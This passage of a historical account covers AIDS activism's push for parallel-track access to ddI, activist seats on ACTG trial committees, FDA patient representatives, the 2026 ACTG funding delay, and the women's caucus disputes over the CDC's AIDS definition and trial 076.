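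The campaign reached its decisive point at the international AIDS conference in Montreal that June. Activists disrupted the opening ceremony and protested against drug companies, but they also presented their work in the scientific sessions. Larry Kramer, who had called Fauci "an incompetent idiot" in print, met him privately and strengthened Fauci's support for parallel track.

ACT UP/New York handed out its research plan there, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which impressed the NIAID statistician Susan Ellenberg. It called for trials of more drugs, with looser entry rules and without placebo groups in which researchers had to count deaths. It also pointed out that trials comparing a new drug with AZT excluded people who could not tolerate AZT, although they needed the new drug most, and it called parallel track "the first real chance" to end that exclusion. Staley (2014),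 in *25 Years Ago*, remembers everyone at an exclusive conference reception talking about the report. He had helped lead the campaign and was writing 25 years later, but Ellenberg's account also suggests that researchers took the report seriously.

Later that month Fauci endorsed parallel track in a speech in San Francisco. He told the press that getting people into trials did not require anyone "to hold a gun to their heads." He had not warned the FDA, the ACTG's researchers or his own superior, James Mason, the assistant secretary for health, who was reportedly angry. Fauci said afterward that he had expected to have to apologize, but that everyone "jumped on the bandwagon." Frank Young, the FDA commissioner, insisted that he had been pushing the idea just as hard. At a congressional hearing on July 19, Mason described a government position very close to the activists'.

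### The release of ddI

When reporters asked Fauci which drug might come first, he suggested ddI. Made by Bristol-Myers, ddI was chemically related to AZT, and early results presented in Montreal suggested that it worked like AZT without the severe side effects. AZT was still the only approved drug against HIV, and many patients could not tolerate it or were getting worse while taking it.

Officials soon realized that a general policy would take a long time to write, so they negotiated the release of ddI separately. The activists wanted the drug available to anyone willing to take an informed risk, while the FDA and Bristol-Myers preferred a narrow release. In late July, officials, company representatives, activists and community doctors met together for the first time, in New York. The FDA normally held such talks with the company alone. The group agreed to release ddI to people with "no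 other options" and spent much of the next two months defining that phrase.

The government announced the result on September 28, 1989. ACTG researchers would enroll about 2,600 people in three Phase II trials of ddI. Outside the trials, people who could not tolerate AZT could get ddI under a treatment IND, and those whose health was declining on AZT could get it under a separate safety protocol. Both options were limited to patients who could not join a trial, either because of its entry rules or because none was near enough.

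Bristol-Myers supplied the drug free for the early release, known as expanded access, but patients paid for their own doctors and laboratory tests. Trial participants paid nothing. Larry Corey, who had chaired the ACTG's executive committee, estimated that most people in expanded access would be able to afford private care. Doctors had to report side effects every month, but they collected much less information than researchers did in the trials.

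### What happened to the trials

Patients joined expanded access much faster than the trials. By March 2, 1990, it had enrolled 7,545 people, compared with just over 700 in the trials, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' "Dear Doctor" Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*, an article in a drug industry newsletter. About 400 people a week were joining expanded access and about 45 a week were joining the trials, which had filled unevenly:

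| Trial | Who could join | What researchers compared | Enrolled by March 2, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | People who had taken little or no AZT | ddI and AZT | 342 of 1,500 (23%) |
| 117 | People who had taken AZT for over a year | ddI and AZT | about 160 of 750 (22%) |
| 118 | People who could not tolerate AZT | Different doses of ddI | 205 of 360 (57%) |

Some researchers thought Cooper's prediction was coming true. Jerome Groopman, a Boston AIDS specialist, had told the *New York Times* in November 1989 that trials would become impossible if patients could take whatever drug they wanted. Corey said expanded access was hurting trial 117 most, and that most of his colleagues had expected this trial to give the first definitive answer about ddI. Thomas Merigan of Stanford reported in the Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access*, in June 1990,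 that weekly enrollment in the three trials had fallen from between 40 and 60 people to 11. The trials had about 1,000 participants by then, and at that rate would have needed almost three more years to fill. Merigan thought expanded access had probably delayed the approval of ddI and ddC, another relative of AZT.

Daniel Hoth, who ran NIAID's AIDS program, disagreed. He said that in their first six months, the ddI trials had enrolled people at least as quickly as any earlier AIDS trials. He also pointed out that expanded access had opened several weeks before the trials, and that probably several thousand patients had entered it in the meantime. Fauci said this was "not a parallel track" but "a head start." Some of the later decline may have come from the news that AZT worked as well at a lower, much less toxic dose.

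Bristol-Myers mainly blamed the press. In Medtech Insight's *ddI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*, Stephen Carter, who led the company's ddI research, said the drop had accelerated after a *New York Times* article in March about deaths among patients taking the drug. He still suspected expanded access had some effect.

Low enrollment in the trials does not by itself show that expanded access drew participants away from them. The company said its records showed that patients in expanded access were following the rules, so they could not have joined a trial. But in March the trials were short about 1,900 people, a quarter of the number in expanded access. The trials would have been full if one in four of those patients had been eligible and willing to join, so even loose enforcement of the rules could have contributed to the shortfall.

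Trial 118 recruited people who could not tolerate AZT, the same reason more than 6,300 people were in expanded access. It still came closest to its target, though the target was small. Everyone in it got ddI, whereas people in trial 117 could be assigned to AZT, which they had already taken for over a year. Patients may have been avoiding the risk of not getting ddI more than they were avoiding research.

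A later trial gives this explanation some support. In December 1990 NIAID opened a comparison of ddI and ddC for people who could not take AZT or were no longer helped by it, so every participant got one of the two newer drugs. NIAID reported that the trial had enrolled 467 people by September 1991, more than its target. But this was only 11 or 12 people a week, about the rate that had alarmed Merigan, and the trial exceeded its target partly because it needed fewer participants.

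Cooper was therefore probably right that early access would slow some trials, but it did not halt them. How much it slowed them is unknown, because nobody had set up a way to measure the effect. Levi found very little hard data for either side. Nobody properly tested Delaney's claim that participants would become more reliable, either.

### Deaths and side effects

By March 1990, 290 people in expanded access had died (about 3.8 percent of patients), compared with two in the trials (about 0.3 percent). A Harvard faculty member called the death rate in expanded access "an absolute disgrace," and hundreds of worried patients telephoned their doctors.

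Most of the difference probably came from who was in each group. Expanded access was meant for people whom AZT had failed, and many of them were taking medicines for severe infections or were too ill to travel to a trial. Nichols explains that initial reviews attributed nearly all the deaths to AIDS itself. But without a comparable group of untreated patients, the figures could not show whether ddI had lengthened or shortened lives.

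The clearest danger was pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Doctors had reported 44 cases by March, six of them fatal. Five of the deaths were in expanded access and one was in a trial, but the rate of such deaths was no higher in expanded access, though the numbers are too small for a reliable comparison. The company prepared a letter warning doctors about the symptoms. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, took the reports as a sign that the system was working, since doctors were reporting what they saw.

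Pancreatitis turned out to be more common than it had first seemed. In *The didanosine expanded access program*, a safety analysis of ddI (didanosine), Pike and Nicaise (1993) found reports of it in 5 percent of the first 7,806 patients, or nearly 400 people. They also found nerve damage and diarrhea, but little of the bone marrow damage that AZT caused. Expanded access thus produced useful safety information about a much larger group than the trials had enrolled, though it could not show how well the drug worked.

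### The formal policy and d4T

A working group of officials, researchers, doctors, activists and company representatives had meanwhile drafted a general policy. The Public Health Service, which included the FDA and NIH, published it for comment in May 1990. The draft largely kept Eigo's rules about who could take part and added safeguards for the trials. A company had to start enrolling people in Phase II before or when it released the drug, which would have prevented the head start that ddI had. It also had to estimate the effect on its trials and appoint a board to monitor safety. One national panel would review the ethics of every program, because many community doctors had no local review board.

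The draft did not settle who would pay. Existing rules let a company charge for an experimental drug in some circumstances, but only to recover its costs. The drug industry's trade association thought the company should bear the expense. Levi doubted that a small firm could afford a program as large as the one for ddI.

The final policy came out in April 1992. That October, d4T, a relative of AZT from the company that made ddI, became the first drug to reach patients under it, four and a half years after Eigo's presentation. By then the FDA had approved ddI, in October 1991, on early evidence from laboratory measures, and activists were arguing about how fast the agency should approve drugs.

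### How much protest, expertise and Fauci each contributed

NIAID had known about Eigo's proposal for 14 months before Fauci endorsed it, so a good design was not enough to change policy. Public pressure gave officials a reason to want the activists' approval. Fauci had been getting harsh personal criticism and, according to a suggestion Levi reports, hoped to reduce it. Congressional committees were investigating Young, who saw AIDS activists as perhaps his last strong supporters. Levi says the two men were in a "bidding war" for the activists' support.

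Protest only partly explains what the FDA did. In the same month as the demonstration at its headquarters, the agency announced that drugs for life-threatening diseases could skip Phase III. A White House task force on deregulation, chaired by Vice President George Bush, had also been urging the agency in that direction.

The activists' expertise mattered most to the policy's content. The protesters had demanded that drugs be released after Phase I, even to patients who could join a trial. Fauci would probably have refused this because he thought trials were essential. Eigo's version let him support wider access without giving up that position. Doctors who treated AIDS patients also helped at the New York meeting, because FDA officials found the case easier to accept from fellow physicians.

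Fauci's choice mainly affected the timing. His speech committed the government before opponents could organize, and Levi thinks wider consultation might have weakened the proposal until it meant little. But the speech left the ACTG's researchers unprepared and resentful. Fauci was less important to the release of ddI, since the FDA and Bristol-Myers had both supported some form of early access in the spring of 1989. The company's consent was essential because no law required it to give the drug away. It gained good publicity and a chance to introduce most of the country's AIDS doctors to ddI before approval.

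Many of the activists were negotiating from the inside for the first time, and some felt uncomfortable. One wondered whether officials were changing a protocol because the change was sensible or because it met his own medical needs. Officials assumed that the activists answered to an organization, as officials did, but the activists took part largely as individuals respected for their knowledge. Activists who had stayed outside the negotiations soon began to question some of the protocols and the people who had helped write them.

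## Winning seats on the committees that ran AIDS drug trials

Parallel track gave patients a way to get a drug once researchers had decided to test it. For publicly funded trials, the ACTG's committees made that decision, and activists had no seats on them until 1990. They won 22 seats that year, after a campaign that included a demonstration on the NIH campus.

### What the committees decided

The ACTG's committees set its research priorities and voted on which trials to fund. Their members were the principal investigators, the researchers who led the trials. An executive committee made the final choices in closed meetings.

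Activists complained that the same few antiviral researchers, among them Paul Volberding, Douglas Richman and Thomas Merigan, dominated these committees and voted for the kind of study they did themselves. Mark Harrington made this argument in *Outweek*, a gay magazine, and the *Village Voice*. Epstein reports that Harrington often compared the ACTG to a secret society. Harrington wrote that it had received more than a quarter of a billion dollars and had managed "only to test old drugs inefficiently and new drugs not at all."

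The Treatment and Data Committee reported in the 1990 edition of its research agenda that the ACTG was putting most of its resources into large Phase II trials of AZT and its relatives ddI and ddC. ACT UP/New York thought these drugs could at best slow the disease. Hardly any drugs were in Phase I, although the committee listed sixty compounds that acted against HIV in the test tube. Harrington added that researchers studying drugs for the infections that AIDS patients caught were badly short of money.

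The list of sixty is weaker evidence than it looks, because drugs that work in the test tube can fail in patients, as suramin did. Soluble CD4, a decoy that researchers hoped the virus would attach to instead of T cells, failed more recently. Samuel Broder told the press it was one of the most important steps they had ever taken, but it had no effect on HIV infection in patients.

The ACTG also made slow progress for reasons other than self-interest. Daniel Hoth of NIAID said that infectious disease researchers were used to publishing their own small studies, and that he had to teach them to cooperate on large ones. Drug companies could also delay trials. Burroughs Wellcome took six months to let NIAID test AZT in combination with a competitor's drug. But antiviral researchers still had a conflict of interest, because they voted on how much of the budget should go to antiviral trials. The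 activists wanted open meetings and community representatives on every committee.

### A closed meeting and a first offer

Fauci was receptive. According to the journalist Bruce Nussbaum, whom Epstein cites, Fauci asked Hoth in 1989 to get the researchers "used to the idea" of working with Harrington and Jim Eigo. The researchers balked. One asked Hoth how they could have a serious discussion about a promising drug with someone who thought peptide T, an unproven treatment, was "the greatest thing since sliced bread." This worry had some basis, because activists varied widely in how much they knew, but a committee could outvote one badly informed member.

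Many scientists also disliked ACT UP's tactics. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Fauci recalled critics complaining that he had given in to "crazy people." He thought he had earned some credibility with the activists by dealing with them anyway.

Fauci went to an ACT UP meeting in October 1989. Afterward some leaders of the Treatment and Data Committee began meeting him for dinner at the Capitol Hill townhouse of his deputy, Jim Hill. According to The Nation Thailand's *Three decades before coronavirus, Anthony Fauci took heat from AIDS protesters* (2020), Fauci promised them that NIAID would include more outsiders, but months passed and nothing happened.

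Late in 1989 members of the committee walked into a closed ACTG meeting uninvited. As a compromise, officials then offered to create a Community Constituency Group, with members from all the communities affected by AIDS, to advise the ACTG at its quarterly meetings. The activists rejected this as token participation because the researchers would still make the decisions in private. They wanted to sit on the main committees and vote, as the principal investigators did.

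### The NIH demonstration

In March 1990 Peter Staley, who was organizing a large protest at NIH, used one of the dinners to warn Fauci about it. Harrington told Epstein that the activists wanted to show Fauci they could still discuss the issues with him. Staley said he knew Fauci had been arguing on their behalf, but that the protest would be in front of Fauci's building. When Fauci tried to talk them out of it, Staley replied that he intended to get arrested as well.

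ACT UP publicized the protest to its chapters and in full-page advertisements in the *Washington Post*. It was harder to explain than the 1988 protest at the FDA. John James of *AIDS Treatment News* pointed out that the public could easily picture the FDA keeping promising drugs from patients, but that outsiders found it hard to assess the dispute with NIH, which was about scientific judgments and priorities. The protesters got around this in one slogan by using simple figures: "Ten years, one billion dollars, one drug, big deal."

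On May 21, 1990, about 1,000 people marched onto the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, where some 200 police officers were waiting. Each affinity group had planned its own action. One set up a mock graveyard, another lay down as if dead, and a third formed a snake, with each section labeled as a different infection. Others occupied Hoth's office. Jim Jensen, a patient in an NIH trial of an immune-system protein, left the hospital to join them, wheeling the device that was delivering his dose. He appears in the footage listed in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Storm the NIH*.

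Staley's group ran through the crowd with colored smoke bombs taped to poles. *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990* (Anderson, 2017) describes two friends boosting Staley onto the concrete awning of Fauci's building. The police pulled him down and handcuffed him. As an officer led him through the ground floor, he met Fauci, who had run downstairs to check that he was all right. Staley said that he was only doing his job and that he had told Fauci he would get arrested. The police arrested 82 people that day.

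The two men later became close friends and tell this story fondly, but at the time Fauci publicly criticized the protest. He told the *Washington Post* that it was "interesting theater" but not helpful, and that it could damage the morale of AIDS researchers. He told the *New York Times* that he was surprised to hear "irrational" language from people he had worked with in meetings. Epstein thinks Fauci surely understood that activists spoke differently on the street because they were addressing a different audience.

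The next month, at the international AIDS conference in San Francisco, Fauci told Harrington that NIAID would open the ACTG's meetings. Each of the Community Constituency Group's 22 representatives would have a regular seat on one of the network's committees, including the executive committee. In return, Fauci wanted the activists to tone down their rhetoric, according to a history by Peter Arno and Karyn Feiden that Epstein cites. He said that people trying to get into the system might have to change some of their methods, but this didn't mean "they have to become Uncle Toms."

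### Protest and negotiation together

In *Lessons from the AIDS Movement*, Staley later explained the strategy to #MEAction, a campaign group for people with chronic fatigue syndrome. He said demonstrations and bad publicity "got us through the door" because officials agreed to meet activists, hoping to prevent more protests. They kept meeting the activists because they were impressed by how much the activists knew. Staley thought protest worked better on government officials than on politicians, since many officials cared about their work and felt guilty when told they were doing it badly.

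He also described civil disobedience as a tool for when easier ones fail. He said activists should first look for allies inside the institution. If someone there blocks them, they can go to that person's boss, and if that fails too, they can demonstrate. ACT UP was always willing to talk to the people it was protesting against.

Staley's account fits the campaign against the FDA better than the one against NIH. By May 1990 the treatment activists already had access to Fauci and were eating dinner with him. He agreed with them about the committee seats, but the principal investigators were opposed. The protest therefore had to make it harder for Fauci to keep putting off a fight with his own researchers. He feared it would instead turn more scientists against the activists.

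Fauci's decision a month later suggests that the protest helped, or at least did no serious harm. He could impose the change on the researchers because his institute paid for their trials. The protest's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of a year of lobbying, and ACT UP was also demonstrating outside the San Francisco conference where he gave Harrington the news. But months of private meetings had produced only promises, so negotiation alone would probably have taken longer.

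The combination also needed people who could both threaten protests and discuss trials. Staley could do both with Fauci at the same dinner, and Fauci trusted him enough to keep talking. Few members of ACT UP had such access.

### How the Community Constituency Group worked

The Group's representatives were elected, and NIH required its membership to reflect all the communities affected by HIV. They included gay men, women, members of racial minorities, people with hemophilia, people who injected drugs and representatives for children. In 1995 Epstein described AIDS activists as full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw drug development, although gay men still had the most influence among them.

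Epstein leaves open whether officials wanted this variety to weaken the experienced activists or just thought it was good politics. Either way, there was a good reason for it, because the ACTG's trials had enrolled mostly white men. The Group was also the first place where activists from all these communities met to talk about AIDS treatment.

The activists soon disagreed about what to discuss. Many from communities of color had waited years to speak to federal officials and scientists, and they brought a broad agenda. Women, minorities and poor people had a strong interest in how patients would pay for care. The experienced treatment activists wanted to keep to the science of trials and told the newcomers to "get up to speed." They were right that the ACTG's committees had no power over health insurance, but the newcomers had few other chances to raise it with the government. An angry dispute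 over trial 076, a study of AZT in pregnant women, then made relations worse.

Members also started with very different amounts of knowledge. David Barr called the Group "a great experiment" but recalled that some representatives with AIDS knew a lot about living with it and nothing about research, and had never seen a trial. They served with Harrington and Martin Delaney, who had been studying trials for years. Nobody had worked out a good way to teach the newcomers.

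The experienced activists could also decide which topics were legitimate. When Jason Heyman, from San Francisco, tried to raise alternative treatments at a meeting of the Group, a prominent East Coast activist told him to leave the room. Heyman complained that activists on the inside became "a wall" between other activists and the establishment, and took offense at the kind of rudeness they had recently used themselves, though he didn't object to their working there.

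It is harder to show that the representatives changed particular trials, though one campaign comes close. Jonathan Wadleigh, a founder of the Committee of Ten Thousand, a group for people with hemophilia, led a campaign to loosen a standard clause in trial protocols that excluded anyone with high levels of liver enzymes in the blood. Many people with hemophilia and many who injected drugs had liver disease, so the clause kept them out of trials for which they might otherwise have qualified. Wadleigh considered the campaign one of his most important contributions, but Epstein does not say how many protocols changed or connect the campaign with the Group's seats.

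The representatives cannot take sole credit for the growing share of women and minorities in ACTG trials, because activists were pressing for it before they had any committee seats.

Opening the meetings also let activists report what researchers said there. In late 1991 Jesse Dobson, a San Francisco member of the Group, described researchers at an ACTG meeting openly wondering what to do next. A new class of drugs, designed specifically to attack HIV, had just failed because the virus became resistant within days or weeks. The activists had gained a say in which drugs the ACTG tested, but there were few good candidates.

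### Activists at the FDA

Activists had a different role at the FDA. Its committees of outside experts vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Anyone can ask to speak in the public part of a meeting, but speakers don't get a vote. In 1995 Epstein wrote that activists had full voting rights on the NIH committees and were representatives at FDA advisory meetings on AIDS drugs.

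In a vote early in 1990, the FDA's antiviral committee unanimously recommended AZT for people with HIV whose CD4 counts were under 500, even without symptoms. In the main trial, which had about 500 people in each group, 33 people on the placebo had developed AIDS after about a year, compared with 11 on the lower dose of AZT. Most people in every group had stayed well. The recommendation meant giving a toxic drug to hundreds of thousands of fairly healthy people to protect a small share of them each year. Ellen Cooper of the FDA had reservations and later said the question was less a scientific one than "a matter of judgment and generalization." Patients had as good a claim as virologists to make that kind of judgment, which is why they might want more than a chance to speak.

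Activists could also influence a decision without voting on it, by changing the rules the committee followed. In 1992 the committee voted eight to three for conditional approval of ddC in combination with AZT. A week earlier the FDA had made its accelerated approval policy official, which let it approve a drug on early evidence if the company later confirmed the benefit. Activists had proposed a policy along these lines. Deborah Cotton, a committee member who voted no, said the FDA commissioner, David Kessler, clearly wanted the drug approved and had sat at the table throughout the two-day meeting. G'dali Braverman, an activist in San Francisco, also thought the meeting seemed "scripted."

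The FDA now appoints patient and consumer representatives to many of its committees and has often given them a vote, but their independence is in question. Millman (2026), in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees*, reports that a University of Southern California study found they frequently have ties to advocacy groups funded by drug companies. At some meetings, more than half of the patient and consumer representatives present had such ties, according to *Patient, consumer reps at FDA adcomms increasingly hold ties*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

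Such a tie does not prove that a representative voted differently because of it. Patients often have their own reasons for wanting a drug approved, so the influence of company money is hard to detect. Millman notes that the FDA has focused less on these conflicts in its efforts to limit industry influence. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide drive to recruit advisers with a wider range of views, including more consumer representatives.

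### The ACTG's community seats in 2025 and 2026

The ACTG still runs trials, now under the name Advancing Clinical Therapeutics Globally, and says it has 59 locations on four continents. Each of the four HIV trial networks that NIH funds has a community advisory board, and so does every research site, according to the *DAIDS CAB Directory* (2025) from HANC, the office that coordinates the networks.

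According to ACTG's *Global Community Advisory Board*, local boards elect members to a global board for two-year terms, and these members can apply to join the network's nonscientific committees. A subcommittee of the global board handles the science. Its members sit on the executive and science committees and on the team that plans each trial, where they comment on the design and on how to recruit and keep participants. This arrangement partly addresses the problem Barr described, since a representative can do useful work without following a technical argument about a protocol. It also means that fewer representatives take part in the decisions activists fought hardest to join.

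The committee that guides the research agenda still does much of the work that activists wanted a say in. Members review trial proposals, nearly final protocols and funding requests, according to a job description from ACTG (2023). They are expected to join at least 80 percent of the committee's twice-monthly calls, which is a large commitment for a volunteer.

There is stronger evidence that the representatives are present than of what they achieve. Harrington said in 2020 that every NIH committee testing drugs had patient advocates, which shows that the seats lasted but not how often the advocates changed a decision. Jim Pickett, a longtime HIV prevention activist in Chicago, was more skeptical, saying in Positively Aware's *No decisions about us without us* that community engagement in the HIV field had never been well funded and was "often performative," and that there was now much less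 of it. One advocate told the magazine anonymously that drug companies fund all of their organizations. These are individual opinions, mostly about HIV policy in general, but they are consistent with the study of FDA representatives.

In 2026 the main threat to committee seats at the ACTG was that the network might close. NIH funds the ACTG and three other trial networks in seven-year cycles, and the current cycle ends on November 30, 2027. NIH had promised to invite applications for the next cycle by August 25, 2026, but did not. It then told the networks to pause any new trial that had not yet enrolled anyone and could not finish before the funding ended. Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits 'pause'* reports that the four networks depend on more than $300 million a year from NIH.

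NIH was also changing its research priorities. In October it released a plan that favors research on how to deliver existing treatments over basic science and trials of new ones. The plan credits community members among its contributors, but *New US HIV research plan* (Collins, 2026) points out that it also describes a review of the recommendations "for alignment with administration priorities."

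Representatives on the ACTG's committees could not settle either question, because their seats give them a say only in how the network spends the money it receives. Advocates had to return to outside pressure. They circulated an open letter to Congress and lobbied its members, and TAG worked with Doctors Without Borders to document the threat to 39 research sites in South Africa.

NIAID finally invited applications on November 20, 2026, with a deadline of March 9, 2027. Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026) credits the release to two years of work by activists, researchers and congressional staff. Advocates had raised the delay with the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, only the day before, according to Save HIV Funding's *Long Delayed Funding Notification for NIH-Funded HIV Clinical Trials Networks is Released* (2026). This probably came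 too late to matter much, since officials would have needed time to prepare the notices. The longer campaign may well have helped, though both groups have an interest in saying so, and NIH had given no public reason for the delay. Harrington, now TAG's executive director, called the networks "the crown jewels of U.S.-funded science" and said the next task was winning full funding for all four.

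## The dispute over trial 076 and the proposal to stop meeting officials

Women in ACT UP/New York had been working on treatment since 1988, mostly apart from the Treatment and Data Committee. Their group, the Women's Caucus, had its own quarrels with the government and for a long time could hardly get officials to listen. By the end of 1990, treatment activists had won seats on the ACTG's committees, and some of the women were as angry with those activists as with NIAID.

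### Who counted as having AIDS

A blood test can show that someone has HIV, but whether that person has AIDS depends on a definition. The CDC's definition at the time was a list of illnesses, based largely on what doctors had seen in gay men. WNYC Studios' radio documentary *Women Don’t Get AIDS, They Just Die From It* names some it left out: cervical cancer, pelvic inflammatory disease (an infection of the womb and fallopian tubes) and recurring yeast infections. A woman with HIV could be very ill with these and still not officially have AIDS.

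The CDC used its definition of AIDS to count cases, but the government also relied on it when deciding who qualified for disability benefits and Medicaid. Phyllis Sharpe, a New Yorker with constant urinary tract infections and chronic fatigue, could not work and applied for benefits in April 1989, but the government refused. She became a plaintiff in a lawsuit that Terry McGovern, founder of the HIV Law Project in Manhattan, brought in the autumn of 1990. McGovern argued that the definition discriminated against women.

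The CDC said it had no data proving that HIV caused these illnesses, and so saw no grounds for changing its list. ACT UP's slogan was "Women don't get AIDS, they just die from it." Epstein, drawing on a book by Gena Corea, explains that researchers kept most women who could become pregnant out of drug trials and did not give pelvic exams to the women who got in, so the trials produced no record of gynecological illness.

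The activists were right that the data were missing, though drug trials were not the best way to collect them. To find out whether HIV causes an illness in women, researchers need to follow both women who have the virus and similar women who don't. NIH had funded a large study of this kind in gay men since the mid-1980s but did not set one up for women until 1993.

The activists' list also had a scientific weakness. Yeast infections and pelvic inflammatory disease are common in women without HIV, so they are weak evidence that a particular woman's immune system is failing. This is a fair reason to leave them out of national AIDS statistics, but a poor reason to refuse benefits to a woman too ill to work. Much of the harm came from using one list both to count cases and to decide who got benefits.

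Women had little chance of getting experimental drugs either. The FDA still kept women of childbearing age out of early research on new drugs. Some women with AIDS said they had offered to be sterilized and still could not join a trial. New York activists calculated in 1991 that women made up 6.7 percent of participants in ACTG trials but 9.8 percent of AIDS cases. The real gap was probably wider, since the count of cases depended on the definition of AIDS that the activists were disputing.

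Sarah Schulman, a member of ACT UP/New York who later wrote its history, told Ordower that the problem lay with drug companies and not the government. She said the companies had shut women out of trials after parents sued over birth defects caused by thalidomide. The FDA's rule shows that the government was responsible too. The problem was not confined to AIDS either. Representative Pat Schroeder complained in Congress about a study, begun in 1981, that used 22,000 doctors, all of them men, to test whether aspirin prevents heart attacks.

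### Katrina Haslip and the CDC

The campaign to change the definition drew on women who otherwise had little in common with ACT UP's members. In 1988 the New York health department tested women entering the state's prisons and found that 18.8 percent had HIV, a higher rate than among men. At Bedford Hills, a maximum security prison north of New York City, prisoners started a group to teach each other about the disease. According to WNYC Studios, it was the first known AIDS organization for women in the country. Katrina Haslip, a clerk in the prison's law library who had HIV, was one of the founders.

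Haslip left prison on September 10, 1990. About three weeks later she broke her parole to take a bus to Washington, where ACT UP was demonstrating for a new definition. McGovern, who had been to many ACT UP protests, said this was the first where most of the speakers were women of color with HIV.

On November 19 Haslip went to the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta with Maxine Wolfe, a 49-year-old veteran of left-wing politics and a leading member of the Women's Caucus. The women had been asking for the meeting for months. Wolfe, who brought a tape recorder, told the CDC's experts that the women were "not impressed by doctors," because doctors had never cared about women. Haslip told them that women with HIV died six times faster than men. A large gap was plausible even if the virus acted the same way in both sexes, because doctors often did not think to test women until they were very ill.

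Wolfe did not think they had changed anyone's mind. As they left, Haslip turned around and said, "I hold you responsible for every woman with HIV who dies, including myself."

### The women and HIV conference

The Women's Caucus had even more trouble with NIAID. Schulman says the women fought for two years to get a meeting with Fauci, and that it "blew up" because he did not respect them. Decades later, Fauci remembered Wolfe as "a tigress" and conceded that people become aggressive when nobody is listening.

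The women also wanted NIAID to hold a national conference on women and HIV. Wolfe said that just to discuss this with officials, they had to hold a sit-in at Daniel Hoth's office, telephone constantly, and send several letters threatening another sit-in. They also confronted him in front of 5,000 of his colleagues at the San Francisco AIDS conference in June 1990. Wolfe pointed out that men in ACT UP were routinely meeting NIAID officials by then.

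The difference arose partly because the men had started earlier with Fauci and wanted to talk about the design of trials, which was his institute's business and something they could help him with. Schulman thinks social position mattered too. Someone who had been to the same university as a drug company executive could telephone him, she said, while people without such connections had to use "much messier strategies." Michelle Roland, the San Francisco activist, said the leading treatment activists closely resembled the researchers they were fighting, because both groups were "smart white men."

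Schulman's more serious complaint is that some of the men had this access and did not use it for women. In her account, they met Fauci and the companies without even mentioning women. This is too sweeping if applied to the whole Treatment and Data Committee, which had attacked restrictive entry rules in general in its research agenda. But the women were also asking for research on how HIV affected women, and the committee had not made that a priority.

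NIAID's National Conference on Women and HIV Infection, held in December 1990, was tense and bitter. As it ended, three women from the caucus ran into members of the Treatment and Data Committee in the lobby of the Sheraton. The men were on their way to a social event with the officials the women had just been arguing with. One of the three women, Risa Dennenberg, described their "fury" in *Outweek*. The men may have seen the evening as part of the job, like their dinners with Fauci, but to the women it looked as if their colleagues were friends with the people who had kept them waiting for two years.

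### Trial 076

Around this time the ACTG was planning trial 076, which would test whether AZT could stop a pregnant woman from passing HIV to her baby. Researchers would enroll women between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy who had CD4 counts above 200 and who, in the researchers' judgment, did not need AZT for their own health. Half would get AZT and half a placebo. Women in the AZT group would take pills until labor and get the drug intravenously during labor, and their babies would take it as a syrup for six weeks. Doctors would then follow the babies for 18 months, because a newborn carries its mother's antibodies and so tests positive on an ordinary HIV test whether or not it has the virus.

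Members of the Women's Caucus denounced the plan at an ACTG committee meeting as "unethical" and "bad science." Epstein reports that they objected, among other things, that researchers were putting fetuses ahead of adult women. After years of keeping women out of trials to protect babies they might one day have, the ACTG was now recruiting them for the sake of babies they were carrying. The women saw the same attitude behind both policies. Howard Minkoff, an obstetrician in Brooklyn, later made a similar criticism, saying that most doctors worried about women only as "vectors" who could infect others and were "completely indifferent to the virus getting to women."

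Parts of the design support the complaint. Mothers would stop getting AZT at delivery, when it could no longer protect the baby, even if they wanted to continue. The FDA's advisers had already recommended AZT for anyone with a count under 500, but the trial accepted women with counts as low as 200. Some of them could therefore get a placebo while doctors were advising other patients in the same condition to take the drug.

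The babies were also at risk. Most babies born to women with HIV do not catch it, even without treatment. To protect a minority, the trial would therefore expose many healthy fetuses to a toxic drug with unknown effects later in life.

The charge of bad science was harder to defend. Earlier studies had found infection rates in babies ranging from about 15 to 40 percent. If researchers had given AZT to every woman and found that 20 percent of the babies were infected, they could not have told whether the drug had worked. A placebo group was the surest way to find out. The trial also measured infection in the child directly, rather than relying on a laboratory sign that might not predict it.

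A trial for the baby's benefit could also serve the mother's interests. Many women with HIV wanted children, or were already pregnant and intended to give birth, and they cared whether the child would live. The activists could fairly say that researchers should also have been studying women's own illnesses, but that was a reason to run more trials, not to cancel 076.

### The charge of racism

Most of the activists who attacked the trial were white. Several African-American women who helped run it answered them angrily. Black and Latino members of the Community Constituency Group then called ACT UP "racist," and the meeting ended in chaos.

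The attack understandably caused great offense. Most of the American children who caught HIV from their mothers were Black or Latino, so these communities had the most to gain if AZT worked. Few Black women held professional positions in AIDS research, and white activists were telling them that their study mistreated women. But Black women in particular had reason, after Tuskegee, to want outsiders to examine any trial that would enroll them. The activists' questions were legitimate, but they had not won the agreement of the women they were speaking for.

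At a conference of AIDS treatment activists held just before a meeting of the Community Constituency Group, some participants made a similar accusation. They called the Treatment and Data Committee's agenda a "white male" approach that concentrated on developing drugs and ignored how patients would pay for care. Moisés Agosto, who had joined the movement after moving to New York from Puerto Rico, found that many people of color saw treatment activism as "an upper-middle class, white gay-boy thing to do." He translated treatment information into Spanish to show them that it was useful.

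In *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis* (1993), Smith thought both camps had shut out people of color. The men who negotiated with officials treated the concerns of people of color as a separate subject. The activists who wanted to organize women with HIV were often unwilling to work with organizations that already served women of color, because those organizations took government money and stayed away from protests. Smith also describes how, during the campaign to change the AIDS definition, some white members and members of color objected to a planned protest as racist. Its planners ended the argument by declaring themselves an affinity group, which needed nobody else's approval.

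Smith was writing for a socialist magazine and wanted a broader movement than ACT UP had set out to be. But her account fits the meeting on 076, where some people felt excluded by the women who claimed to speak for excluded people. Schulman remembers a more practical relationship, in which women with AIDS who needed to travel to a hearing could simply ask ACT UP's fundraisers for the fare and a hotel.

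### The proposal for a moratorium

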